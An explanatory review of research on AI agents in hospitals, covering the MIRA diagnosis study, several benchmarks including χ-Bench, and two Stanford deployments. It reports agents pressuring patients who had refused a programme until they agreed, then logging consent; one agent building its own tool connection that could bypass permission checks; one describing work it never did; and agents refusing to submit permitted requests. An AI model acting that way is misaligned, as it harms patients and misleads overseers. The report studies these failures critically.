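MIRA diagnosed 88.9 per cent of the 574 cases correctly. It missed only 2 of the 148 appendicitis cases, but was right in 72.4 per cent of pneumonia cases and 77.6 per cent of urinary tract infections.

These figures treat the hospital's discharge diagnosis as the right answer, although the Boston doctors may have known things that nobody wrote down. Ferber and colleagues therefore had two groups of physicians work through 311 of the cases with the same simulated patient and the same tools, on a screen that resembled a commercial EHR. One group had four board-certified physicians with 7 to 11 years of experience. The other was meant to reflect the usual staffing of German emergency departments and had a radiologist, a specialist in cancer and blood diseases, and four residents, one of whom had just taken the licensing exam.

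| | MIRA | Four board-certified physicians | Mixed group of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis, all cases | 87.8% | 78.1% | 71.1% |
| Correct diagnosis, pancreatitis | 95.2% | 78.6% | 61.9% |
| Requested a physical examination | 97.1% | 87.8% | 88.4% |
| Share of recorded blood tests requested | 51.1% | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| Share of recorded scans requested | 55.3% | 61.5% | 62.5% |

MIRA's lead over the board-certified group amounts to about 30 of the 311 patients. The differences were marginal for pulmonary embolism and cholecystitis, and MIRA and the board-certified physicians did equally well on pancreatic cancer. Some of the cancer patients arrived with a confirmed diagnosis, which MIRA and the physicians could look up.

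If every case counts as a separate trial, the overall lead is very unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.0003). But four board-certified physicians each handled about 78 patients alone, so the result depends heavily on how those four performed. If three of them had been right 84 per cent of the time and the fourth only 60 per cent, the group would still have averaged 78 per cent. Another four physicians might have scored noticeably higher or lower.

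### Tests, treatment and admission

MIRA typically requested seven more of the recorded blood tests per patient than the board-certified physicians. The interface may explain part of this gap because it offered no ready-made panels. A doctor who would normally order a full blood count with one click had to tick each value separately, which is tedious for a person but easy for an LLM.

Requesting more of the recorded tests is not necessarily better, since an agent could get a perfect score by ordering everything. The researchers therefore also used the Tversky distance, a measure that counts an unnecessary test twice as heavily as a missed one:

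```
distance = 1 - shared / (shared + 2 x extra + missed)
```

Suppose the record contains 36 blood tests, and an agent requests 18 of them plus two others. The distance is 1 - 18 / (18 + 4 + 18), or 0.55, where 0 is a perfect match. MIRA's distance for blood tests was 0.607, against 0.784 for the board-certified physicians. For scans, it was 0.508 against 0.628. The physicians had requested more of the recorded scans, so their larger distance suggests they also requested more scans the Boston doctors had not ordered.

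Even a perfect match would not prove that the testing was good, because some blood values in the record come from routine panels that the patient may not have needed, according to the supplement.

In treating patients, MIRA requested 53.5 per cent of the procedures in the record, compared with 38.3 per cent for the board-certified physicians. For appendicitis, it requested all 124 keyhole removals of the appendix under the exact code. Its prescriptions followed guidelines more often than the physicians' did, by an average of 35 percentage points. Both comparisons cover only patients whom MIRA and the physicians had all diagnosed correctly, so they exclude treatment that follows a wrong diagnosis.

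A board-certified physician checked 468 of MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients. He found no severe drug interactions, no conflicts with allergies and no doses unsuitable for the patient's kidneys, but he found 11 wrong numerical doses and 15 wrong routes, such as a tablet where an injection was needed. The absence of severe problems is reassuring, but a sample of 56 patients could miss a problem that affects one patient in 30.

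The main test could not show whether MIRA would send anyone home, because all 574 patients had been admitted and the Admission tool was the only way to close a case. The researchers therefore wrote 80 more cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism, based on 20 real ones, and gave a modified MIRA the option to discharge patients. It admitted all 38 patients who needed admission, along with 9 of the 42 who could have gone home. Unnecessary admissions are safer than wrongful discharges, but they would strain a crowded hospital.

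### What the referees objected to

The *Peer Review File* covers four rounds of review. They began when MIRA was still called AIDOC, a name it shared with a radiology company. The researchers made substantial changes in reply to the main objections:

| Objection | Response |
|---|---|
| LLM judges based on GPT-4o scored an agent based on GPT-4o | A physician rechecked samples and agreed with the judges on 94.5 to 100% of items |
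| The metrics rewarded long lists | Credit for "continue home medications", and new measures that penalise unnecessary orders |
| The comparison group had only six physicians, four of them residents | A second group of four board-certified physicians |
| The diagnoses were too clear-cut | A fuller account of how the cases were chosen, and a physician's check of 90 diagnoses |
| The environment was static and too tidy | Tests with six variations of the simulated patient, but the same environment |

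The recheck largely resolves the concern about the judges. It also found no favouritism in the judges' scores for 37 patients who had both a MIRA diagnosis and a human one, but disagreements were so rare that it could have missed a small bias.

The objection about long lists changed the interpretation of one result. In the first draft, MIRA recorded 94.6 per cent of patients' home medicines and the physicians recorded 5.1 per cent. MIRA had instructions to enter every drug, whereas some physicians wrote "continue home medications", a normal shortcut that scored zero. The published version gives full credit for the shortcut and reports 95.2 per cent for MIRA, 12.5 per cent for the board-certified physicians and 18.1 per cent for the mixed group. Many physicians had entered only part of the list. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* now presents this as a measure of complete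 documentation, not clinical skill. The result is still useful because busy doctors tend to put off work such as entering 26 medicines for one patient, which MIRA did.

The guideline results may have a similar weakness. The prompt for MIRA's planning model asks it to cover intravenous drugs, supportive measures, antibiotics and painkillers, which overlap heavily with the categories the guideline test scores. A physician who knows that pancreatitis calls for intravenous fluids but does not enter them in a simulation gets the same score as one who does not know. The 35-point lead therefore probably overstates the difference in medical knowledge.

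### Which objections remain

The new physicians made the comparison much fairer. One referee had wanted a board-certified emergency specialist included, but neither group had one because Germany has no such certification.

The objection about clear-cut cases is still reasonable. The researchers replied that they had removed only 26 of 600 reviewed cases, and only because essential information was missing, such as a chest X-ray from another hospital. But an earlier, automated step had already excluded patients whom the emergency doctors first admitted with a completely different diagnosis from the one at discharge. The remaining patients could still have vague complaints and several other illnesses, but the Boston doctors had been on the right track from the first day. An agent would be especially valuable for the excluded patients, but MIRA's accuracy on them is unknown.

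The simulated patient is also easier to interview than many real ones. One referee called it a "perfect historian" because its answers come from a summary that a doctor had already organized. The researchers replied that generally fewer than half of its statements were relevant to the diagnosis, and that these were spread through the conversation. That makes the dialogue less artificial, but the simulation still does not reproduce a patient who is confused, forgets a drug or changes their story.

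Ferber and colleagues also made the simulated patient anxious, convinced of having cancer, convinced of being healthy, able to speak only French or only German, or of a different sex from the one in the record. MIRA's accuracy fell by 1.2 to 10 percentage points. They call this stable because no drop remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. But with 80 patients per variation, the experiment was too small to rule out a real loss. The largest drop occurred when the patient's sex differed from the record, and its plausible range was 2.5 to 17.5 points.

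The researchers declined a referee's proposal for a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, which they considered a separate study. In it, a clinician would secretly play the part of the EHR and introduce delays, shortages and results for tests that the Boston doctors never did. The researchers also declined to survey the physicians on how realistic the simulation had felt, because too much time had passed for reliable answers. They turned down a request to test several thousand more cases, so all the main results come from one hospital's records. GPT-4o may have seen some of those records in training, so the researchers suggest treating its figures as a possible upper bound.

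### AMIE: reasoning about treatment without a record

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) approaches the same work through conversation. It interviews a patient, suggests possible diagnoses and, in a newer version, looks up medical literature to help plan treatment over time. Its plans are text, so a clinician would still have to enter every order. MIRA places orders but has no tool for looking up guidelines.

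The two systems also went through different tests. One study of AMIE used human actors in 159 scenarios and assessed the quality of the consultation in detail. Actors can respond in ways that a written history does not anticipate, but the MIRA team points out in the *Peer Review File* that AMIE's actors included medical students, residents and nurse practitioners, who may describe symptoms more neatly than ordinary patients do. A referee who praised AMIE's evaluation as more nuanced also accepted that the two tests measure different things. AMIE's tests give more evidence about how well an LLM talks with patients, while MIRA's give more about whether it can turn a decision into a valid order.

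Ferber and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary. An agent could look up current guidelines as AMIE does, then prepare the prescription as MIRA does. Nobody has shown that the combination would be more accurate than either system alone.

### Does the benefit come from acting or from the model?

The physicians had the same tools as MIRA, so the tools alone cannot explain its higher score. The comparison does not show how much the tools helped MIRA, because Ferber and colleagues do not report running GPT-4o on the same patients without them.

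Hager and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested several LLMs on cases from the same database and concluded that the models were not yet reliable enough to manage patients on their own. MIRA did better, especially on treatment. But the earlier models received the written history directly, while MIRA had to ask questions to obtain it and had a separate planning model. The improvement could come from the newer model, the planning or the tools.

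A cleaner experiment would run the same model in three ways:

| Version | What the model receives | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| History only | The patient's account | Names a diagnosis and recommends tests |
| Complete file | The account and all first-day results | Names a diagnosis and recommends treatment |
| Agent | The main complaint and the tools | Gathers the facts, then diagnoses and treats |

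If the agent beat the first version, the researchers could estimate how much seeking out results helps. Comparing it with the second, which has the complete file, would show how much accuracy the agent loses by having to find the facts itself. The agent might well score lower, since it requests only about half of the blood tests. It could still be useful, because without it a member of staff has to assemble the file and enter the orders afterwards.

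The physician who checked 90 diagnoses had all the first-day data and judged the recorded diagnosis correct in every case. The board-certified physicians who had to collect the data themselves were right in 78.1 per cent of their cases. The two figures are not directly comparable, because confirming a diagnosis is easier than finding one, but the gap suggests that much of the difficulty lay in asking for the right information. MIRA requested examinations and blood tests more consistently than the physicians, which may account for part of its lead. A good checklist or ready-made test panels might have given the physicians some of the same benefit.

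More thorough testing also costs money. One referee said that an agent that is more accurate only because it orders more tests is "just expensive". MIRA's extra requests were mostly for cheap blood tests, and it did not order more scans than the physicians. The researchers nevertheless propose adding a second agent that tracks spending and flags costly orders. They point to MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which several LLM roles work on a diagnosis together and one of them tracks the budget. According to the *Peer Review File*, MAI-DxO cut diagnostic costs by about 20 per cent compared with physicians while improving accuracy. It worked on written case descriptions, so its savings may not carry over to an agent that orders tests in a patient record.

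### One visit, with no second day

MIRA can write in a record, but it holds a goal for only one emergency visit. The harness starts it by presenting a patient, and the case ends when MIRA calls the Admission tool. MIRA has no trigger to restart it when new data arrive.

This limit doesn't show in the simulation because test results come back within seconds. In a real laboratory, a blood culture, which looks for bacteria in the blood, can take days. By then MIRA would have closed the case, and someone else would have to notice if the bacteria were resistant to the antibiotic it had chosen.

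The simulated patient's condition does not change in response to treatment either. One patient with diabetes had a dangerously high potassium level of 7.0, and MIRA ordered insulin with glucose to lower it. The reviewing physician considered this reasonable but wanted clearer instructions. The simulation supplies only the first value of each test, so MIRA could not check whether the potassium had fallen or whether the insulin had lowered the patient's blood sugar too far.

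Another patient had a pulmonary embolism. MIRA correctly started two blood thinners together, warfarin and enoxaparin, but did not record that the enoxaparin should stop after five to seven days. Ward staff would normally notice the omission. MIRA lacks the stored goal and the timer set for day five that an agent would need to do the same.

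## How reliably do agents complete orders and administrative work?

An agent can order a potassium test with a few requests, but getting a US insurer's approval for a scan can take dozens of steps across several programs. Researchers measure such work with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored the same way for every agent. The first benchmarks for hospital agents tested short orders in a single record. On one of the longest benchmarks, published in May 2026, the best agent completed 28 per cent of the tasks.

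### Short orders in a virtual record

*MedAgentBench* (2025) gives a model access to a virtual EHR with 100 patients and more than 700,000 records. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, two internal medicine physicians wrote the 300 tasks in *MedAgentBench*, and an agent has eight rounds to finish each one. A task might be to check a patient's potassium and, if it is low, order the right replacement dose. The agent reads and writes with the same FHIR requests it would use to book a blood test.

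The first test covered 12 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Results varied widely between types of task, and the paper concluded that the models were not ready to serve as highly reliable agents. A second version gave the agent calculation tools and a memory that stores a new instruction after each failure. *PhysicianBench* (2026) points out that the benchmark's 300 tasks follow only 10 templates. A lesson from one failure could therefore apply to about 30 similar tasks, so the memory may help less in a hospital than on the benchmark.

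*PhysicianBench* also tests agents in a working record system. The best of its 13 agents completed 46 per cent of the tasks in a single attempt, and no open-source model got above 19 per cent.

### How small errors add up

The small errors that can spoil a 20-click booking matter even more in longer tasks. With 98 per cent accuracy per step and independent errors, an agent's chance of completing the whole task would be:

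```
 8 steps:   0.98^8    =  85%
20 steps:   0.98^20   =  67%
40 steps:   0.98^40   =  45%
```

In practice, errors are rarely independent. An agent that misunderstands one insurer's form may fail every case that uses that form and do well on the rest. Two agents with the same average success rate can therefore differ greatly in how reliable they are at a particular job.

### Prior authorization on the screen

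Prior authorization is a good test of long tasks because it involves two organisations, many documents and a strict order of events. Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026), in *χ-Bench*, describe the process in detail. In outline, it runs like this:

1. Clinic staff check whether the patient's insurer requires approval for the treatment.
2. They look up the insurer's policy, which lists the medical criteria and the necessary documents.
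3. They collect the documents and ask the doctor for anything that is missing.
4. They fill in the insurer's form and submit everything.
5. A nurse at the insurer compares the case with the policy. The nurse can approve it, ask for more information or pass it to a physician.
6. The physician decides, sometimes after a call with the treating doctor, known as a peer-to-peer review.
7. The insurer sends a letter. The clinic records the authorization number or appeals.

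In *HealthAdminBench*, Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026) tested agents that do administrative work by clicking and typing. They spent more than 100 hours observing hospital staff, then built imitations of an EHR, two insurers' websites and a fax system. Of their 135 tasks, 60 concern prior authorization, 60 concern claims an insurer has refused to pay, and 15 concern orders for medical equipment. In some of the harder tasks, the agent has to notice that a document is missing or invalid and stop.

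Each task consists of subtasks, such as finding a diagnosis code or attaching the right note, and counts as complete only if the agent gets all of them right. GPT-5.4 completed 82.8 per cent of the subtasks, more than any other agent, but only 26.7 per cent of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks, at 36.3 per cent.

The average task has 12.6 subtasks. If GPT-5.4's errors had been spread evenly and independently across subtasks, it would have completed about 9 per cent of tasks of that length (0.828^12.6). It completed roughly three times as many, which suggests that its errors clustered in certain tasks.

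The scores also depend heavily on how the model sees the screen. Steel.dev's *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a leaderboard page from June, collects results from several set-ups, including these three for Claude Opus 4.6:

| How Claude Opus 4.6 worked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The researchers' harness, with screenshots | 14.8% |
| Anthropic's own software for controlling a computer | 36.3% |
| The researchers' harness, with a labelled list of buttons and fields | 51.9% |

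According to Bedi and colleagues, real hospital software usually lacks the stable labels that the list relied on, so the screenshot results are probably closer to what a hospital would get. Their imitations of this software also leave out login codes and session timeouts, which would interrupt an agent.

Newer models have scored higher. Steel.dev lists 51.9 per cent for both Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but these figures come from Anthropic's own version of the test. Anthropic gave the models written guides to each website, ran every task once and used Opus 4.8 to grade the free-text answers. The older Sonnet 4.6 scored 45.2 per cent in the same set-up, only 6.7 points lower.

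### χ-Bench: 75 cases and a large handbook

χ-Bench (the Greek letter chi stands for "clinical healthcare in-situ") removes the difficulty of reading a screen and adds others. Its builders, at the company Actava AI and several universities, simulated 20 healthcare applications, which an agent operates through 87 MCP tools. The simulation contains 50 patients and about 90 healthcare workers. The agent also receives a handbook of 1,290 documents, developed with clinicians and managers at Johns Hopkins Medicine, which holds the procedures and the medical and insurance policies. The instructions for a task state the role, the case and the general rules, and the agent has to find the procedure in the handbook.

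The 75 tasks form three groups of 25:

- **Prior authorization:** the agent works for the clinic, gathering evidence and submitting the request.
- **Insurer's review:** the agent works for the insurer and takes the case through nurse and physician review to a decision.
- **Care management:** the agent acts as a nurse who phones a high-risk patient, asks for consent to join a support programme, assesses the patient's needs and writes a care plan.

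In one prior authorization case, a 67-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer needs a PET/CT scan to show how far the cancer has spread. The insurer requires four kinds of document, and two are in order. The pathology report is in the files, but nobody has attached it, and the doctor's note does not explain how the scan would affect treatment. The agent has to attach the report, ask the doctor for an addendum and submit the request again.

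The average task takes a person 21 steps, and the longest takes 40. Many steps are final because the agent cannot edit a request after submitting it or passing it to the next role.

An attempt succeeds only if it passes two checks. First, ordinary software inspects the simulator's records, including the final status, the required letters and any changes outside the agent's own case. Then an LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.7, decides by majority of three votes whether the agent's reasoning fits the evidence and cites the right policy.

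### Which tasks the agents completed

Chen and colleagues tested 30 combinations of model and harness, with three attempts at every task. Their main measure, pass@1, is the share of tasks an agent completes in a single attempt. The stricter pass^3 is the share it completes in all three attempts. Pass^3 suits hospital work because every patient's request needs to succeed and a final step can't be retried. The table shows the four agents with the highest pass@1 and one much cheaper agent. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses from Anthropic and OpenAI, and GLM-5.1 is a Chinese open-weight model.

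| Agent | pass@1 | pass^3 | Prior authorization (pass@1) | Insurer's review (pass@1) | Care management (pass@1) | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 28.0% | 18.7% | 18.7% | 41.3% | 24.0% | $6.47 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 26.2% | 12.0% | 24.0% | 34.7% | 20.0% | $1.30 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 24.4% | 10.7% | 24.0% | 17.3% | 32.0% | $9.91 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 20.9% | 9.3% | 29.3% | 32.0% | 1.3% | $1.29 |
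| OpenAI Agents SDK, GLM-5.1 | 18.7% | 12.0% | 18.7% | 33.3% | 4.0% | $0.27 |

A pass^3 of 18.7 per cent looks poor, but it is much higher than chance would produce. If Opus 4.6 had a 28 per cent chance on every task, it would complete only 2.2 per cent of them three times in a row (0.28^3). The published percentages allow a full comparison:

| Successes in three attempts | Tasks expected at a uniform 28% | Actual tasks, Opus 4.6 |
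|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 46 |
| One | 33 | 9 |
| Two | 13 | 6 |
| Three | 2 | 14 |

So Opus 4.6 could do some tasks reliably and most not at all. This pattern was clearest in the insurer's reviews, where the model completed 11 of the 25 tasks at least once and 10 of those all three times. In care management it completed 12 tasks at least once, but only one of them all three times. A single success is therefore a good predictor of how an agent will do on the same insurer's review next time, but a poor predictor of how its next phone call to the same patient will go.

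The results for prior authorization, pooled over all 30 agents, give a strong hint about which cases are manageable:

| What the case required | Tasks | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble a complete request and submit it | 8 | 37.8% |
| Find and supply missing documents | 12 | 1.6% |
| Get more evidence from the doctor before submitting | 5 | 2.2% |

Agents on the insurer's side had much the same weakness. When the right decision was to put a case on hold and ask for more information, they succeeded in 0.6 to 11.1 per cent of attempts, depending on the stage at which they took over.

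The insurer's agent had its highest success rate, 54 to 56 per cent, in peer-to-peer reviews, although Chen and colleagues call this the hardest stage. One likely reason is that an agent that takes over at this point has only the call, the decision and the letter left to complete.

### When both sides are agents

In a second experiment, two GPT-5.5 agents worked on the same 23 prior authorization cases, one for the clinic and one for the insurer. Working alone, the clinic's agent had completed 30.4 per cent of these cases, but the pair completed none.

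A large drop was likely in any case, because an attempt succeeded only if both agents passed every check. GPT-5.5 had completed 32.0 per cent of the insurer's reviews alone. If the two agents had failed independently, about 10 per cent of the joint cases, or roughly two of 23, would have succeeded. At that rate, zero successes would occur by chance about one time in ten.

In the two-agent test, two requests never reached the insurer, and in 18 cases the insurer's agent did not complete the physician's decision. This agent had to start reviews from the beginning, whereas many reviews in the single-agent test began partway through. Neither agent asked for a peer-to-peer review in the five cases that required one, but they held two in cases that didn't.

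### Twenty-five cases in one session

Office staff work through a queue, so Chen and colleagues also gave an agent all 25 cases of one group in a single session. They ran three sessions per group with each of two agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Averaged over the three groups and both agents, the success rate fell from 22.7 to 3.8 per cent.

Codex and Claude Code finished similar numbers of prior authorization cases, even though Codex filled its context window and compacted the conversation about five times per session, while Claude Code had a far larger window and never compacted. The context window was therefore not the main obstacle. Both agents tended to open many cases, save partial work and move on, with a median of 21 cases open at once in the sessions that the researchers inspected. A harness could avoid this by starting a new session for each case and loading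 only that patient's stored goal and record.

In these sessions, both agents scored 8.0 per cent on prior authorization, an average of two cases in 25, although Chen and colleagues report that neither agent submitted a single authorization. They do not explain the discrepancy. The passes may come from the five cases in which the agent was supposed to seek more evidence before submitting. Agents almost never passed those cases when they worked on them one at a time, so in the queue they may have passed partly because they submitted nothing. One of the two statements may also be wrong. Either way, the score is poor evidence that the agents could obtain authorizations when working through a queue.

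### How the attempts failed

Of the 6,750 attempts in the main test, 5,886 failed. Chen and colleagues sorted the failures by cause:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong medical or procedural judgement, with the facts available | 35.4% |
| A required step left undone | 23.3% |
| Ran out of time, went in circles or refused to act | 15.6% |
| Misread the text of a policy | 13.2% |
| Faulty tool call | 10.7% |
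| Fault in the test software | 1.0% |
| Invented facts or results | 0.8% |

The shares are approximate because Claude Opus 4.7 summarized most of the failures and a program sorted the summaries by their wording. In nearly half of the failures in the third group, the agent reached the 30-minute time limit, which a hospital could extend.

In several failures, the agent seemed to behave like a chatbot, writing about the task instead of completing it. In a shoulder surgery case, Grok 4.3 gathered all the evidence and opened a request but left the form empty. The system reported 16 missing fields. The model had the information to fill them all, but it stopped and recommended "next steps" to the user. In a cataract case, the same model described the whole review without making any tool calls. Anyone who read only its final message could have thought the case was nearly finished.

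Kimi K2.6, another Chinese model, left out the prefix of a tool's name. The error message listed the correct names, but the model tried other ways to reach the tools and eventually wrote its own program to connect to the server. It ran out of time before starting the patient's assessment. In a real hospital, the harness should block such workarounds, since they could bypass the permission checks.

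Agents also opened, on average, only 29.3 per cent of the policies that the correct solution relied on, and those that opened more generally scored higher. Removing the handbook's procedures cut GPT-5.5's success in insurers' reviews from 32.0 to 17.3 per cent, but longer instructions did not always help. In prior authorization, it did slightly better with no handbook than with only half of it, because with half it kept checking and then refused to submit. Adding worked examples of successful cases did not consistently improve the results of any of the three agents that Chen and colleagues tested with them.

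### Patients who had already refused

In 15 of the 25 care management tasks, the simulated patient begins by refusing to join the programme. In 337 failed attempts, about one in six of all care management failures, the agent kept rewording the offer until the patient agreed. One patient with kidney failure and diabetes said he was fine with his routine and that every programme added paperwork. GPT-5.4 kept offering him different terms until he gave in, then recorded his consent as valid.

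An agent under pressure to complete a goal could easily do this with real patients, and nothing in the record would look wrong. A hospital could reduce the risk by having the harness end the call after a clear refusal.

The scoring of these tasks is also a problem, because an agent could fail by following the handbook exactly. Chen and colleagues say the handbook required the agent to accept that patient's first clear refusal and close his case. But under their scoring rules, closing the case counts as a failure, and a refusal task succeeds only if the patient eventually agrees after a respectful conversation.

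Respectful persuasion was sometimes possible. Claude Opus 4.6 explained to a woman with heart failure what the programme could and couldn't do and assured her it would not contact her daughter. She agreed to join, then said she was taking her blood thinner only every other day because of the cost. Because of the scoring rule, the low results for care management partly measure how well agents persuade reluctant people, which many hospitals would not want them to attempt.

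### How much weight the scores can bear

The ranking of the top agents is uncertain, partly because there were only 75 tasks. Opus 4.6's success rate was 28.0 per cent, with a plausible range of about 20 to 37 per cent that overlaps with the ranges of several other agents. Claude Opus 4.7 also drafted the cases, played the patients and judged the results, which may have biased the results towards related models. When GLM-5.2 judged the same attempts, Opus 4.6 fell to 21.8 per cent while GPT-5.5 stayed at 20.9. With either judge, the agents failed at least 70 per cent of the time.

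No agent completed any of 17 tasks in 90 attempts. These tasks may be very hard, or their scoring may contain errors. Chen and colleagues made only a small human comparison, in which one healthcare worker who had not helped build the benchmark completed 13 of 15 tasks. This shows that a person can do most of this work, but the comparison is too small to give a reliable human success rate. All the tasks follow the rules of US managed care, so the results are of little use for judging how agents would perform in hospitals in countries where doctors rarely need an insurer's permission.

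The models date from spring 2026, and newer ones are probably better. Backlist's *Claude Code sets a CHI-Bench healthcare-agent record* reports a new high for Opus 4.8 but gives no score. The closest evidence for current models comes from a broader test, *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which has 75 tasks in diagnosis, specimen assessment, research and data management. In October results, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 57.3 per cent of the tasks, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each completed 50.7 per cent. None of the tasks involves an insurer. Each model had only one attempt, so the results don't measure consistency.

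### Choosing what to delegate

Since agents succeed mostly on certain tasks, a hospital should measure an agent separately on each type of case. An agent that completes 28 per cent of all cases would be useless for general clerical work, but it could be valuable if the hospital knew which types it completed every time.

Three successes in a row are too few to establish that an agent is reliable. An agent that succeeds 37 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of passing three attempts in a row (0.37^3). To rule out a success rate below 95 per cent with the same confidence, a hospital would need about 60 successes in a row. It could run these attempts in a sandbox, or have staff check every request before the agent submits it.

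The hospital also has to identify in advance which cases an agent can handle. Agents did best when the file was complete, but staff usually learn whether it is complete by working on it. Ordinary software can do part of this sorting by comparing the insurer's list of required documents with the files in the EHR. This would catch a missing pathology report, but a person or a separately tested model would have to check whether a doctor's note explains how a scan would affect treatment. Cases with gaps could then go to staff, and the agent could assemble and submit the rest.

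For common types of case, detailed instructions may help more than a better model. Steel.dev reports that task-specific instructions raised the scores of agents in the researchers' harness above 90 per cent on HealthAdminBench. But someone has to write the instructions and update them whenever an insurer changes its rules. The hospital will then have specified most of the steps itself, so a fixed workflow might do the same job at a lower cost.

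## What are hospitals using, and what has it achieved?

Hospitals already use software sold as agents, but most of the published research comes from tests outside live patient care. Xu and colleagues classified the studies in their survey by how the researchers had tested each system:

| Test setting | Studies |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 103 |
| Simulation | 38 |
| Records of past patients | 30 |
| Pilot, with limited use under close supervision | 6 |
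| Prospective study, with real patients and a protocol set in advance | 6 |

These groups cover at most 183 of the survey's 223 studies. Even the prospective group doesn't strictly follow its definition, since it includes a case study on estimating heart rate from an optical sensor.

A review by a different Xu looked at named products and research systems. Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026), in *AI agents in clinical practice*, graded 29 of them by the strength of their evidence:

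| Tier | Evidence | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | No peer-reviewed evaluation | 20 |
| E1 | An early test, live or simulated, that does not measure effects on patients | 9 |
| E2 | A prospective comparison that measures effects on clinical work | 0 |
| E3 | A randomised or similar trial with outcomes that matter to patients | 0 |

Some of the nine barely qualify for E1. Oracle's Clinical AI Agent qualified based on company and press reports, and Google's MedGemma is a medical model, not an agent.

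Both reviews stopped searching in October 2025, so they missed two evaluations of working systems at Stanford.

### Screening surgical patients at Stanford

Some patients who need surgery also have heart failure, diabetes or other conditions that surgeons prefer not to manage alone. At Stanford Health Care in California, hospitalists (doctors who specialise in hospital inpatients) share the care of these patients, an arrangement called surgical co-management, or SCM. Somebody first has to find the right patients among the next day's operations. Wang, Keyes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool to Triage*, describe a tool called SCM Navigator that does this screening:

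1. The day before surgery, the software collects each patient's anaesthesia assessment, medication list and scheduling details.
2. Code rules out patients who will go home the same day, have surgery at another site or belong to an outside group of doctors.
3. An LLM compares the notes with a list of criteria, such as a past stroke or kidney disease. It answers "affirmative", "maybe" or "negative" and cites evidence from the record.
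4. A second call to the LLM puts the answer into a fixed format, and the software writes the result and the reasons into Epic.
5. A hospitalist reads the list and decides whether to share the patient's care.

SCM Navigator starts on a schedule and can write a recommendation, but it cannot order a consultation. Wang and colleagues contrast it with autonomous agents that direct their own steps. They call it an "agentic workflow", but it is a fixed workflow because it follows predefined code paths. They chose this design for the usual reasons of predictability, cost and ease of auditing.

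Before deployment, the researchers compared the tool with routine practice on 232 past cases for which three reviewers had agreed on the right answer. Hospitalists had identified 55 per cent of the eligible patients, while the tool, running on OpenAI's o3-mini, identified 91 per cent. The researchers had also developed the tool on these cases, so its figure is probably too high.

The live evaluation ran from September 2025 to February 2026 and covered 6,193 operations. The tool flagged 1,582 of them, 1,429 with a strong flag and 153 with a weak one. Hospitalists recorded their own decision in 1,077 cases:

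| | Hospitalist expected to share care | Hospitalist did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tool flagged the patient | 284 | 203 |
| Tool did not flag the patient | 19 | 571 |

The tool flagged 94 per cent of the patients whom the hospitalists wanted to see, and the hospitalists agreed with 58 per cent of its flags.

The true sensitivity may be lower, because hospitalists gave feedback on 31 per cent of flagged patients but only 13 per cent of the others. This makes missed patients look rarer than they were. If the cases with feedback were typical of their groups, the totals for all 6,193 operations would be roughly:

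```
Correct flags:   62.5% of 1,429 strong + 23% of 153 weak  = about 930
Missed:          3.2% of 4,611 patients without a flag    = about 150
Sensitivity:     930 / (930 + 150)                        = 86%
```

By the same method, specificity would rise from 74 to 87 per cent. The estimate could be too pessimistic if hospitalists were more likely to comment on an unflagged patient when they disagreed. But they could see the tool's answer before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

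Wang and colleagues examined all 19 missed patients and attributed only two of the misses to the LLM. In seven cases, the criteria were incomplete. One patient, for example, was actively using drugs or alcohol, which the criteria did not mention. In others, the anaesthesia note lacked important information, complications arose later or the hospitalist had apparently clicked the wrong button.

Many false alarms also came from gaps in the instructions. The tool flagged 30 patients whose level of care ruled out co-management, often because they were going to intensive care, where the hospitalists do not share care. It flagged another 22 under a surgical service that the scheme did not cover. The largest group, 76 patients, met some criteria but did not seem ill enough to the hospitalist. The researchers reviewed 30 of these and found that 12 clearly qualified, despite the hospitalist's judgement.

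The paper reports no patient safety events in six months. It did not measure complications, length of stay or time saved, so the benefit to patients is unknown. This is E1 evidence on Xu, Ko and Kvedar's scale, although it comes from far more real cases than most studies in that tier.

### Drafting discharge summaries

MedAgentBrief, also from Stanford, drafts the summary of a hospital stay that a patient's other doctors receive after discharge. It runs every night and emails the physician a draft for each patient in the morning. It writes nothing in the record, and the physician can use, edit or ignore the draft. *JAMA Network Open* published an evaluation of MedAgentBrief in May 2026.

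*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes how the drafting works. The model first writes a summary from the admission note and the latest progress note. It then goes through the remaining progress notes in date order, adding important information and labeling each new statement with its source note. A final step checks the summary for unsupported claims. As with SCM Navigator, programmers fixed the order of the steps.

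The pilot ran for ten weeks from August 2025 on a 24-bed unit with 11 physicians, according to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*. The software produced 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges, and physicians used some of its text in 57 per cent of those discharges. They also rated 100 summaries as the software had written them:

| Physicians' assessment | Summaries out of 100 |
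|---|---|
| Something missing | 25 |
| Something inaccurate | 20 |
| Something invented | 2 |
| No potential for harm | 88 |
| Likely to cause moderate harm | 1 |

By these ratings, at most 11 summaries had mild potential for harm, fewer than the 21 that Stanford's article reports. In the most serious case, the draft noted a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but left out that the patient had already finished the nine-day treatment and was taking the tablets to prevent an unrelated problem. Another doctor could have mistaken the tablets for unfinished treatment, although independent reviewers saw no risk.

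Physicians left the draft unused in 165 discharges, but only 12 of the 100 ratings were of unused drafts. If physicians ignored the worst drafts, the true error rate is higher than the measured one.

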